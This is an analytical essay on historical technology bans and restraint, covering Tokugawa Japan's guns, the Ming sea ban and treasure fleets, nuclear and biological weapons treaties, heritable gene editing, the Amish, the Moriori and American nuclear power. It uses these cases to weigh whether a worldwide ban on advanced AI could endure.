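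Japan's foreign rivals never gave up guns, and European gunsmiths kept improving them. Japan was safe mainly because no foreign power tried to conquer it. Diamond argues that giving up guns could work only in isolation, because a European prince who banned them would soon have been conquered or forced to get them back from a neighbour. He is wrong that the guns disappeared, but events after 1853 support his point about isolation. In 1979 Watt doubted that a long peace in a closed feudal society could prove that people can control technology in general. The enforcers of a worldwide ban on AI would need at least as much control over every faction as the shogunate had over the lords, and even that much control did not stop Sendai.

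An AI ban would need better detection than the shogunate had. Sendai's gun works ran for generations, and thousands of villagers kept unregistered guns. The shogunate could tolerate this because a few hundred extra muskets were not enough to overthrow it, and it could register them later under an amnesty. Enforcers of an AI ban could not be so tolerant, because a single hidden project could end the ban.

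The Tokugawa were most successful at passing their rules on to later generations. Officials and village headmen kept registers, renewed licences and inspected travellers for more than two centuries, long after everyone who remembered the civil wars had died. But these controls did not create a lasting national taboo against guns. Enomoto shows that Japan's strict modern gun laws began under the American-led occupation after the Second World War, not under the Tokugawa, as many people believe. By the end of March 1946 the authorities had confiscated more than 380,000 hunting guns, along with nearly 400,000 other rifles.

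The same institutions also preserved the ability to make guns. Paying idle gunsmiths kept them loyal, but it also let them pass on their craft, and the shogunate could order 10,000 guns within two years of Perry's arrival. A government that paid AI researchers to stop working would likewise preserve their skills if it let them train successors.

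## The Ming treasure fleets and the sea ban

The other standard example of a society giving up a technology comes from China under the Ming dynasty (1368 to 1644). The court banned private sea trade in 1371, a generation before it began sending great fleets across the Indian Ocean, and kept the ban until 1567. It sent no more great expeditions after 1433. Some of the knowledge behind the largest ships also disappeared, although it is hard to establish how much or when. The popular account combines these three developments into one story, in which China sent out the world's largest fleets in the early fifteenth century, then scrapped the ships, destroyed the records of where they had been and forbade its people to go to sea.

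### The seven voyages

The emperor Yongle took the throne from his nephew in 1402 and began building ships the next year. He gave command of the fleets to Zheng He, one of the eunuchs (castrated palace servants) who had fought for him. The fleets carried silk and porcelain out and brought back pepper, foreign envoys and animals such as giraffes. They also carried thousands of soldiers, who captured a pirate chief in Sumatra and a king in Sri Lanka. According to *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans*, most historians reject a rumour that Yongle was looking for his nephew, who had vanished in the fighting, because a search would not have required seven costly voyages.

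| Voyage | Ships | Crew | Farthest region reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1405–07 | 255 or 317 | 27,800 | South-west India |
| 1407–09 | 249 | Unknown | South-west India |
| 1409–11 | 48 large ships, probably with others | Over 27,000 | South-west India |
| 1413–15 | 63 large ships, probably with others | About 28,000 | Persian Gulf |
| 1417–19 | Unknown | Unknown | East Africa |
| 1421–22 | Unknown | Unknown | East Africa |
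| 1431–33 | Over 100 large ships | 27,550 | East Africa |

The crew figures are fairly consistent, but the ship figures are less certain. Court orders from 1403 and 1404 total 255 ships, though most of the orders do not mention the voyages. Other records give the first fleet 62 large "treasure ships", which some historians add to the 255 and others count among them. The sources also disagree about dates and routes. *Perpetual Happiness*, Shih-shan Henry Tsai's biography of Yongle, states that the third voyage reached the Persian Gulf and the fourth reached Africa.

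Historians also dispute the size of the treasure ships. The dynasty's official history, completed in 1739, lists the largest as about 447 feet long and 183 feet wide, and Tsai accepts similar dimensions. Church (2005), in *Zheng He*, tested that claim against shipwrecks, an 11-metre rudder post from the Nanjing shipyard and written sources from before 1597. She chose that cutoff because the official figures may come from a novel published that year. Witt (2015), in *Sanbao taijian Xiyang ji tongsu yanyi*, a bibliography of research on the novel, reports that Church concluded the ships were more likely 200 to 250 feet long. Even that would make them very large for their time. Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's Greatest Explorer* gives a maximum of 70 metres, or about 230 feet, which it estimates was three times the size of Columbus's ships. If Church is right, later Chinese shipbuilders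 had less knowledge to lose than the popular account assumes.

### Cost, the Mongols and the eunuchs

The oldest explanation for the end of the voyages is that China could not afford them, but several historians have concluded that they did not overburden the treasury, and some think they made money. Officials complained at the time that Yongle was spending huge sums on exotic and useless things. Tsai writes that the expeditions cost millions of ounces of silver and led to hundreds of thousands of deaths. That death toll must be too high, since seven crews of about 28,000 come to fewer than 200,000 men. The government was certainly short of funds, but Yongle was also building a new capital at Beijing, rebuilding the Grand Canal, fighting the Mongols and occupying Annam, now northern Vietnam. His grandson, the emperor Xuande, gave up Annam in 1427 because it was too expensive to hold, but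 still sent out the seventh voyage a few years later.

Another explanation is that the Mongols on the northern frontier were a more serious threat than anyone overseas. The move to Beijing took the court away from the southern shipyards and closer to the Mongols. But the worst crisis, the Mongols' capture of the Zhengtong emperor, came in 1449, 16 years after the last fleet came home. The northern threat therefore better explains why later governments never revived the voyages than why the voyages stopped.

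A third explanation is the rivalry between the civil officials, who had risen through education and examinations, and the eunuchs who ran the fleets. Older accounts add that the officials' Confucian beliefs made them hostile to trade. But the worst hostility between the two groups came later, and many senior officials respected Zheng He. Some historians therefore think the officials were defending their institution more than a philosophy.

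### A contest over the treasury

*The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings* (Siu 2023, *Journal of Chinese History*) develops this last idea into an argument about who controlled the government's money. The palace and the civil government shared central treasuries, for which eunuchs held the keys and officials kept the accounts. The emperor had the final say, but this caused little trouble under the first Ming emperor because he was as frugal as his officials.

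Yongle's ambitions were far more expensive, and the voyages let him bypass the officials. The government paid for the voyages, but the emperor kept the proceeds. His edicts let the eunuch commanders draw money and goods directly from the treasuries. When the fleets returned, their cargoes went into stores that other eunuchs controlled. Because the emperor had sole authority over foreign relations, officials could not use these goods without his permission.

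Siu estimates that the court resold pepper in China at a gross profit of 700 to 1,900 per cent or more. The voyages could therefore enrich the emperor while draining the officials' budget. Their cost was a fairly small part of government spending, but officials feared the precedent. If an emperor could decide what to spend and leave them to find the money, they would lose any influence over the budget.

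The officials got a chance to object in 1421, when lightning burned down three new palace halls. Yongle took the fire as a warning from Heaven and invited criticism. The officials were afraid to attack his whole programme, so they focused on the voyages, and he suspended them. The fire went out four days later, which convinced the officials that they were right. The sixth voyage had already been ordered and went ahead, and Yongle later imprisoned some of his critics.

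After that, the voyages depended on who was stronger at court. Yongle sent Zheng He out again early in 1424 but died that summer. His son Hongxi, who owed the throne to the officials' support, cancelled the voyages when he took power and died within a year. Xuande, who resembled his grandfather Yongle, revived them in 1430. Xia Yuanji, the finance minister who had opposed them for years, had just died.

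Xuande died in 1435 and left the throne to Zhengtong, who was eight. The officials now controlled the court and set out to make sure nobody could restart the voyages. They abolished the post in charge of sea-going ships, moved sailors to river transport and had ships broken up or converted into boats unfit for the deep sea. They stopped most official production of silk and porcelain, and sent foreign envoys home by way of Malacca, on the Malay peninsula, where they had to change ships. They also audited the palace and took control of the treasuries from the eunuchs. In 1436 they gave the emperor a fixed income in silver, worth 15% of the tax grain, and kept the government's money separate.

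Siu's argument explains the timing better than the others, because each stop and restart coincided with a shift of power at court. It is weaker on whether the voyages paid for themselves. A gross profit on pepper may leave out much of the cost of building the ships, feeding 27,000 men and giving presents to foreign kings. If the voyages were profitable, the officials could also have kept them going after 1435 and taken the money themselves. Siu answers that they wanted to deny later emperors an excuse to raid the treasury, which is plausible but hard to prove. Siu also accepts that the Mongol threat, the decline of piracy and the state of the economy played a part.

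### What happened to the ships and the records

Chinese shipbuilding continued after 1435. The court chronicle records the order to break up or convert ships only for the coastal province of Zhejiang, though Siu infers that the policy was wider. In 1439 Zhengtong, still a boy, ordered a new sea-going ship for envoys from Bengal. In 1446 he wanted to punish a senior official for delivering another ship late, and in 1447 the court had one built for envoys from Java. Private shipbuilders went on making vessels that could reach Japan and South-East Asia. But China probably lost the experience of building the very largest ships and of organizing fleets as large as the treasure fleets. Without new orders, that experience would have faded within a generation or two.

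The story that officials destroyed the records comes from Yan Congjian's 1574 book about foreign countries. By his account, the Chenghua emperor (reigned 1465–1487) asked about the earlier voyages, and senior officials got rid of the archives to discourage him from sending new fleets. Siu repeats this in a footnote, citing Yan. In the version historians usually quote, an official named Liu Daxia hid the files and said they ought to be destroyed, which leaves open whether anyone destroyed them. Yan wrote about a century after the event, so his account is weak evidence of what happened to the papers.

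The records may never have been in a single archive that could be burned, since *Zheng He*, an online encyclopedia article, says they were likely scattered among several departments. Much also survived elsewhere. Three men who sailed with Zheng He wrote books about the countries they saw, and Zheng He and his officers left stone inscriptions listing the voyages. Any attempt by officials to erase the route to Africa failed, because a military handbook of the early seventeenth century preserved sailing charts, on which a British consul in 1886 identified more than 160 places between China and East Africa.

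### How the private ban worked

The first Ming emperor banned private sea trade in 1371, at first to deal with pirates and with defeated rivals who had fled to the islands. Foreign trade was legal only through official missions that brought tribute to the court. The law punished private traders with death and sent their families and neighbours into exile. The emperor also wrote the ban into instructions for his descendants, which made it awkward for them to repeal.

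Historians have usually treated the ban as a policy against trade. Siu (2022), in *Maritime Exclusion Policy in Ming China and Chosŏn Korea, 1368-1450*, argues that revenue was also an important motive, since a ban on private merchants gave the state a monopoly. The court also wanted to assert its authority over the coast and keep precious metals and firearms technology from leaving the country. Yongle had a strong reason to enforce the ban while his own fleets were trading. After 1435 the court no longer had a large overseas business to protect, and its interest in the ban declined.

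Coastal officials had wanted to relax the ban even earlier. In 1431 the government of Zhejiang asked the court to let people fish near the shore. Xuande, who had just sent out the seventh voyage, refused. In 1437 the officials governing in Zhengtong's name granted a similar request from another coastal region. Fishing was a cover for trading with foreigners, and reports of smuggling gangs became more common around this time. Siu concludes that private trade grew because it filled the gap left by the state fleets, and rejects the older view that the strictness of the ban caused the growth. However, the number of recorded cases is an imperfect measure of smuggling, since it also depends on how hard officials were looking.

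Many of those officials were smugglers themselves. Most of the smuggling cases that Siu found in court records up to 1529 involved local officials or military officers. They commanded the harbours and patrols, so they could trade more safely than anyone else and charge others who wanted to join them. Ch'oe Pu, a Korean official whose ship drifted to China in 1488, found merchants on the south-east coast openly selling foreign goods. *Perpetual Happiness* describes a secret trading network that ran from the port of Haicheng, near modern Xiamen, to Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and Malacca.

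The court alternated between tightening the ban and making exceptions. In 1449 the rebel Huang Xiaoyang attacked the coast with more than 300 ships and besieged Guangzhou for months. The court reissued the ban that year and twice more by 1460. In the same period it legalized coastal shipping in Fujian, and later in Zhejiang. By the 1510s it had allowed foreign merchants to trade in Guangdong.

The court made its most serious attempt to enforce the ban in the 1540s, when it sent an official named Zhu Wan to suppress smuggling. He had some success, but many wealthy coastal families lived off the trade, and the court removed him after accusations that he had killed people without authority. Over the next two decades raiders overran much of the south-east coast. Most were Chinese, although the Chinese called them Japanese pirates, and many had turned to robbery because they could not trade legally.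 In 1567 the court relented and licensed private voyages from Haicheng, the old smuggling port, though it still forbade trade with Japan. Piracy soon fell to a very low level.

The ban was officially in force for 196 years, but for most of that time it raised the price of foreign goods without keeping them out, and the officials best placed to enforce it had the most to gain from breaking it. A ban on advanced AI would have the same weakness. The fewer people who had such a system, the more valuable it would be, and inspectors would know better than anyone how to hide one. Smugglers also had to sell goods that customers could see, but someone with a secret AI system could sell its results as the work of people.

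The halt to state expeditions held much better than the ban on private trade, although later emperors could have reversed the decision to stop them. An expedition required the resources of an empire and was impossible to prepare in secret, while a trader needed only a boat and a friendly official. As AI became cheaper to build, a ban on it would become more like the ban on private trade.

### Diamond's argument from unity

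Jared Diamond, who also used Japan's guns as an example, argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that one court could stop China's ocean voyages because the country was politically unified. No ruler could do the same in Europe, which was divided. Several rulers and nobles turned down Columbus's plan before Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain accepted it. Once Spain had profited, its rivals had to follow. On this view, only a unified world can stop pursuing a technology, because in a divided one people keep trying until somebody succeeds.

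The events of 1435 partly support Diamond. A small group of officials who controlled one child emperor ended the largest naval enterprise of the age. But it took them several attempts, because emperors had twice restarted the voyages after earlier cancellations. A unified state can reverse its policy in either direction, and unity had also allowed Yongle to launch the fleets.

Unity also did little to stop private merchants, who kept going to sea despite the ban of 1371. One decision was not enough to keep the technology out of use. Diamond's argument works for projects that only a central government can afford, but it doesn't show that a unified society can give up a technology altogether. A world government would face the same limit.

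Historians have also objected that China and Europe had different reasons to sail. European rulers wanted to buy Asian spices and silk without paying middlemen. China produced silk and already received spices from foreign and Chinese traders, so it had little reason to look for a route to Europe. The sociologist Jack Goldstone has compared the end of the voyages to the American decision to stop sending people to the Moon, because in both cases the destinations did not justify the cost. India and South-East Asia were also divided among rival states, but none of those states sent fleets across the Atlantic or the Pacific. Political division may have helped Europe's explorers, but it was not enough unless rulers also wanted something that the voyages could bring them.

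Diamond attributed China's unity and Europe's division to geography, citing Europe's mountains and indented coast. The economic historian Philip Hoffman replied that China is more mountainous than Europe. Whatever the cause, the argument from political division has some force for AI, since its builders expect very large gains and several governments are competing for them.

### When seaborne rivals arrived

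The Portuguese sailed into the Indian Ocean in 1498 and met no Chinese fleet. In 1511 they captured Malacca, whose king had gone to Nanjing a century earlier with some 540 people to pay homage to Yongle. Zheng He had used the port as a base, and Yongle's protection had kept it safe from neighbouring Siam. The Ming court sent no ships to defend it against the Portuguese. By then China had already gone decades without its former influence over the Indian Ocean.

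The Portuguese could not do the same to China itself. Ming coastal forces defeated them near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522, and Chinese gunners copied Portuguese cannon. In 1557 the court let the Portuguese settle at Macao after they helped fight pirates. The Manchus did conquer the Ming in the seventeenth century, but they came overland from the north-east, where the officials had expected trouble.

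China did not suffer a decisive defeat by a European navy until the First Opium War, about four centuries after the last treasure fleet, when Britain's force included steamships. It is hard to blame the decision of 1435 for a war so much later, because dozens of governments could have rebuilt the navy in the meantime. The delay does show that a powerful state can lag in an important technology for centuries before a rival takes advantage. China could do so because Europe was far away and European warships improved slowly. A country that gave up AI while others continued would be unlikely to have that much time.

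### The Ming case and the four conditions

The two policies come out very differently on the four conditions for a lasting ban.

| Condition | End of the state expeditions | Ban on private sea trade |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting motive | Yes. Officials went on opposing palace adventures, and after 1449 the Mongols gave them another reason | Weak. The court's interest fell once its own fleets stopped trading |
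| Rivals who abstain | No. Nobody nearby had such fleets at first, but the Portuguese arrived in 1498 | No. Foreign merchants kept buying from smugglers |
| Breaches caught and reversed | Yes. Officials blocked every later attempt to send new fleets | Rarely. Many of the enforcers were smugglers |
| A ban handed on | Yes, by custom and without a formal law | On paper until 1567, with growing exceptions |

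Neither policy was relinquishment. The first cancelled a state programme. The officials of 1435 wanted to stop one part of the government from using ships for a particular purpose, and China went on building and sailing ocean-going vessels. The closest equivalent for AI would be a government that closed its own largest project but left companies free to use their chips and engineers. The ban on private trade restricted who could use ships, and the court that imposed it kept the largest fleet in the world for itself.

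## Modern bans, religious communities and the wider record of restraint

Japan's guns and China's treasure fleets are only the best-known cases of restraint. Matthijs Maas keeps a list of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He has counted about 160 candidate cases and says many need further analysis.

### Technologies nobody built

Some of the cases in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay are delays. For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanized sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and infighting among officials slowed India's nuclear weapons programme. Other cases are projects that governments dropped. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological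 weapon. In the early 1990s the American military research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

Maas finds that worries about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure explain only a few of these decisions. More often a project looked too expensive or unlikely to work, or its backers lost a dispute between institutions. He finds this encouraging, because it gives people who want restraint more than one way to bring it about. But such reasons don't make restraint last, because they stop applying when circumstances change. DARPA gave up on thinking machines, for example, and companies returned to them when they began to work.

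Maas also thinks his list is too short. It includes only cases with public records, and people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed better than things nobody built. When a state rejects a weapon because of the risk, later observers may assume the weapon would never have worked.

But the list may also be too long. It includes the Tokugawa gun ban, which never existed. Maas says electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries of the time stored far less energy than a tank of petrol, which may be enough to explain the loss. He also credits treaties with ending weather control of the kind the United States tried in the Vietnam War, but the Americans stopped seeding clouds there in 1972, five years before the treaty against such weather control opened for signature.

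A historian who claims that people held back from a technology has to show that they could have had it and that it was worth having. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that anyone who thinks an invention came late must examine every part, material and manufacturing process, and ask whether the result would have been practical. The writer Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to estimate when 166 inventions first became possible. Of these, 107 appeared within 50 years of the earliest plausible date, according to a passage quoted by (Roughly) Daily. The aeroplane, for example, needed a light and powerful engine, and Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) explains that none existed until about 1880. The Wright brothers flew in 1903.

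Potter's figures suggest that people seldom overlook a useful invention for long, so in many apparent cases of restraint, a necessary part may have been missing. But his list contains only things that somebody eventually invented, so it can't show how often people leave something unbuilt for good.

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, keeps a stricter list, limited to cases in which somebody had a large incentive to go ahead. By October 2023, the list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, had only three investigated cases: nuclear power, artificially cooling the planet, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

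### Abandoned nuclear weapons programmes

Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, of which 17 launched a programme and 10 acquired deliverable weapons. That means 21 of the 31 did not acquire them, which supports Maas. But 10 of the 17 that launched a programme got the bomb, so most serious attempts succeeded. One of the ten, South Africa, built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it in the 1990s, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes.

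The oldest of these renunciations have lasted about 60 years, and rivals did not abstain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons while the other members promised never to acquire any. The history website Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence because it lacked effective verification and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out. The states outside it included India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, all of which have had nuclear weapons.

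Detection has worked better than one might expect. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a civilian nuclear industry makes a parallel weapons programme easier to notice and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. It credits this largely to governments that had feared the opposite and took precautions. An AI ban that allowed some licensed work might benefit similarly, because inspectors would already be in the buildings. But the gap between permitted and forbidden work would be smaller. Reactor fuel needs much more processing before it can go into a bomb, while a licensed AI model might need only more training.

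Catching a violator did not always stop it. Inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in 1992, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. Israel reversed two other projects by bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria.

Many states that gave up the bomb had American protection as a substitute, which now looks less reliable to some of them. A survey in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026) found that most South Koreans want nuclear weapons, amid concern about American defence commitments. Relations between treaty members have also worsened. Hossain (2026), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife*, reports that their review conference ended in May without an agreed document, for the third time running. The United Nations disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers not to assume that they could keep their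 own weapons while other states continued to go without.

None of this amounts to humanity giving up nuclear weapons, since nine states have them, and a ban on AI that left nine states with it would not amount to giving up AI. The closest the world came to giving up nuclear weapons was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the United States proposed while it alone had the bomb. The United States offered to give up its weapons once international controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and the plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers mostly treat this failure as a warning. One of them, Boudreaux, argues that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead. That would be a problem for any AI ban proposed by the country with the best AI.

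### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme. He was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Britain then proposed a treaty whose draft banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, as Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

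Months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with 52 sites. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that the whole system employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps 15,000 more at military laboratories. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of any site's activity. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and could have produced thousands of tons within a year of an order.

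Western governments had at least one good clue to the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts. Davis thinks the West missed the programme partly because it had given up its own. Governments closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood biological weapons. A civilization that had renounced AI might likewise have few people within a generation who could recognize a secret AI project.

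A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. This is a discouraging precedent for the MIRI draft treaty, which relies partly on whistleblowers, because tens of thousands of people had worked on the Soviet programme. Exposure did not end the programme. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied a programme that he knew existed. Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the same officials in charge. Talks on opening the military laboratories failed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. Russia now denies again that there was ever an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the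 Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Even so, the convention remained in force, and the United States did not rearm. Biological weapons gave the Soviet Union little power over the United States, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davis writes that missiles with plague warheads were ready before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence of them and concludes that the Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska. Either way, the United States could misjudge its rival for 14 years and remain safe. A country that had given up advanced AI could not safely make the same mistake unless it had some other way to deter a rival that had built it.

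The Biological Weapons Convention still has its original weakness, the lack of an independent inspection body (Prior, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, 2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that members were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August, ahead of a review conference in 2027. The American government has accused Russia, China and North Korea of failing to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

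### Heritable gene editing

Editing the genes of a human embryo can change the person who grows from it and that person's descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR has made this fairly easy since about 2012. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had shown that it was safe and society broadly agreed. Like the call for a prohibition on superintelligence, this was a conditional pause. Many countries also have laws against the practice.

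In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not said so publicly. A journalist exposed the project after finding it in a register of clinical trials. Scientists around the world condemned He, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* counts gene editing among the technologies that people have successfully resisted, with this one known exception.

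Nobody could undo He Jiankui's genetic edits, which the children carry and may pass on. But the breach did not spread. The children gave China no power over anyone, and each further use of the technique would have needed a clinic and willing parents. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease also have a good substitute, since they can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A stolen AI model, by contrast, could run on thousands of machines within days.

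The norm is about a decade old and already under pressure. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe, which is one of the conditions the summit set.

### The Amish

The Amish are a Protestant group whose ancestors came to Pennsylvania from German-speaking Europe in the eighteenth century. More than 400,000 live in North America. They accept some technologies and refuse others, mainly according to what each would do to the community. Each congregation, of perhaps 20 to 40 families, has its own rules and reviews them twice a year. A telephone in the house might replace visits to neighbours, so many congregations allow only a shared one in a shed outside. Members may ride in a car but not own one. Where the rules forbid grid power, workshops run their tools on compressed air.

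The Amish rules against cars and power lines are about a century old, dating from when both were new. Violations are easy to notice in a small congregation. Offenders who confess can be forgiven, and those who refuse face expulsion and shunning. Commonly 85% or more of the children choose to join as adults. The rules still change over time, though. Congregations have split over them, and one branch accepted cars in the 1920s.

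The Amish have done well at preserving their motive for abstaining and passing it on. They have never needed their neighbours to abstain too, though they do need to be left alone. The American army defends people who refuse to fight, Congress exempted the self-employed among them from Social Security, and in 1972 the Supreme Court let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. In Europe, where the movement began, the last Amish congregation merged with another church in 1937.

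A community could probably live without AI in the same way, inside a state that used AI and protected the community. This would preserve its members' way of life, but it would not reduce the danger that other people's AI posed to them.

### The Moriori

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, by about 1500. According to their traditions, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua grew tired of fighting between groups and forbade killing. Men could still fight with sticks to settle a quarrel, but had to stop as soon as anyone drew blood. The rule lasted for perhaps 300 years, although there is no exact date for its beginning in oral tradition.

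For most of that time the Moriori had no outside rivals. A British ship arrived in 1791, and its crew shot a Moriori man in a scuffle. The elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and should greet later visitors with signs of peace.

In late 1835 about 900 Māori from two New Zealand tribes arrived with guns, on a ship whose crew they had forced to carry them. Roughly 1,700 Moriori lived there. At a council some of the younger men argued that Nunuku's law could not apply to invaders, but two senior elders insisted that it was a moral obligation whatever the consequences. The council agreed to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The newcomers attacked before it could make the offer. They killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest, and by 1862 only 101 Moriori were left.

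The Moriori renounced killing rather than a technology, and without guns they might have lost even if they had fought. Their rule met three of the four conditions for a lasting ban unusually well: people wanted to keep it, breaches were rare, and each generation taught it to the next, so firmly that most Moriori kept it even when doing so might get them killed. It failed because of outsiders who had never agreed to it. Descendants of the Moriori formally renewed the covenant of peace in this century, under the protection of a state.

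### American nuclear power

A technology can also stall without anyone renouncing it. In 1973 the American government expected nuclear reactors to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s. AI Impacts points out that no reactor begun after 1978 opened until 2023.

Reactor construction slowed even though nobody banned it. AI Impacts mainly blames safety rules that kept getting stricter until new plants no longer made economic sense. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 added to public opposition, but orders had already collapsed because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and borrowing had become expensive. How much of the slowdown counts as restraint therefore depends on how much of the extra cost came from public fear and how much from the difficulty of building reactors well.

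AI Impacts estimates that some countries have forgone $1 billion to $10 billion in value a year, and lost 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, by limiting nuclear power. Few people noticed the loss because coal and gas supplied electricity instead. Research slowed elsewhere too, and countries building reactors today still use types developed before 1970.

AI Impacts thinks regulation could stifle AI in the same way while the rest of society carries on. This would be much easier than creating a world government. But other countries kept building nuclear reactors, and China has built dozens. The American slowdown may not last either, because a ban that depends on a technology being unprofitable can end once somebody needs it badly enough. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which the owner plans to restart.

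### Where AI differs

The table compares these cases on four points that affect how hard a renunciation is to keep.

| What people gave up | Do the early steps pay? | Does it give power over abstainers? | Can others undo a breach? | Is there a substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Partly, through civilian reactors | Yes, unless an ally protects them | Sometimes, before the first bomb | An ally's protection |
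| Biological weapons | Yes, as ordinary biotechnology | Little over a nuclear power | Mostly, if they find the sites | Other weapons |
| Heritable gene editing | Partly, through embryo research | No | No, but it spreads slowly | Embryo testing |
| Cars and grid power (Amish) | Yes | Yes, but the state protects them | Yes | Hired drivers, compressed air |
| Killing (Moriori) | Not applicable | Yes | No | Fights to first blood |
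| New reactors (United States) | Only after years of building | No | Yes | Coal and gas |
| Advanced AI | Yes, at nearly every step | Possibly decisive power | Perhaps not | Human work and narrow software |

The most important factor is probably whether a technology gives its users power over those who abstain. The Moriori were the only people here who gave up something that outsiders could use to conquer them and had nobody to protect them. Their society collapsed within weeks of the invasion. Everyone else either had a protector or lost little by abstaining. If advanced AI gives its owner decisive power, abstainers will be as vulnerable as the Moriori unless everybody abstains. If it is more like nuclear power, a useful technology with tolerable alternatives, they could hold out for much longer.

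Whether a technology's early steps are profitable affects who has to be persuaded to give it up. Teller's giant bomb would have cost a fortune before it was of any use, and only a government could have wanted it, so a few officials could refuse it. Maas lists long development with no profitable intermediate products among the features that made restraint easier in the past, along with a single institution in charge and public aversion. He judged in 2022 that AI had these features weakly or not at all. The 2026 polls suggest that public aversion has since grown, but several AI companies are competing, and they sell each model while they develop the next.

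AI Impacts is more hopeful, arguing that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread. Most new work in a field happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation shuts down such a cluster, it does not usually reappear abroad. Countries that flout international norms rarely attract the best researchers, and at several stages of chip production, only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work. This argument is strongest for abilities that nobody has developed yet, because others can copy the designs and skills behind existing ones.

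### What decades can show about millennia

None of these modern cases has shaped a technology for a thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues concede the same about their own examples. This is partly because some of the technologies are so new. Nuclear weapons are 81 years old and CRISPR gene editing is about 14, so no ban on either could have lasted that long. These cases therefore don't yet show whether restraint can last a thousand years.

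A few decades of success are weak evidence that a ban is durable. Suppose one ban in ten is durable, with a 0.01% chance of failing each year, and the rest are fragile, with a 1% chance. A fragile ban has a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, so seeing a ban last that long raises the chance that it is durable only from 10% to 15%. If it lasted 500 years, the chance would be 94%.

Even when added together, many short bans provide limited evidence about how long a ban can last. If a set of bans has gone n years in total without a failure, a statistical rule of thumb puts the highest plausible yearly risk of failure at about 3/n. Suppose all 160 of Maas's candidates were genuine bans and each had lasted 50 years without a breach. That would total 8,000 years, yet the yearly risk could still be as high as 1 in 2,700, more than five times the level that gives a ban an even chance of lasting 10,000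 years.

The real evidence is much weaker than that. Several of the candidates failed, and cases are listed as successful restraint because they lasted. The cases are also not independent, because most come from the same few decades, when the great powers did not fight one another directly and the United States protected many of the states that abstained. Even a hundred bans that lasted through the same 50 years would be little evidence of how any of them would fare in a world war. Failures can also be absent from the record. We know about the Moriori because some survived to tell their story, but earlier peoples who gave something up and lost everything may have left no trace.

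AI Impacts accepts that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which helps in judging a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000. The writer Matthew Barnett has argued that existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, but that a 1,000-year ban would need something far more drastic, probably a worldwide police state. AI Impacts replies that a police state would not last any better. Each generation has to convince the next that an institution is worth keeping, and institutions that rely less on force may be better at that.

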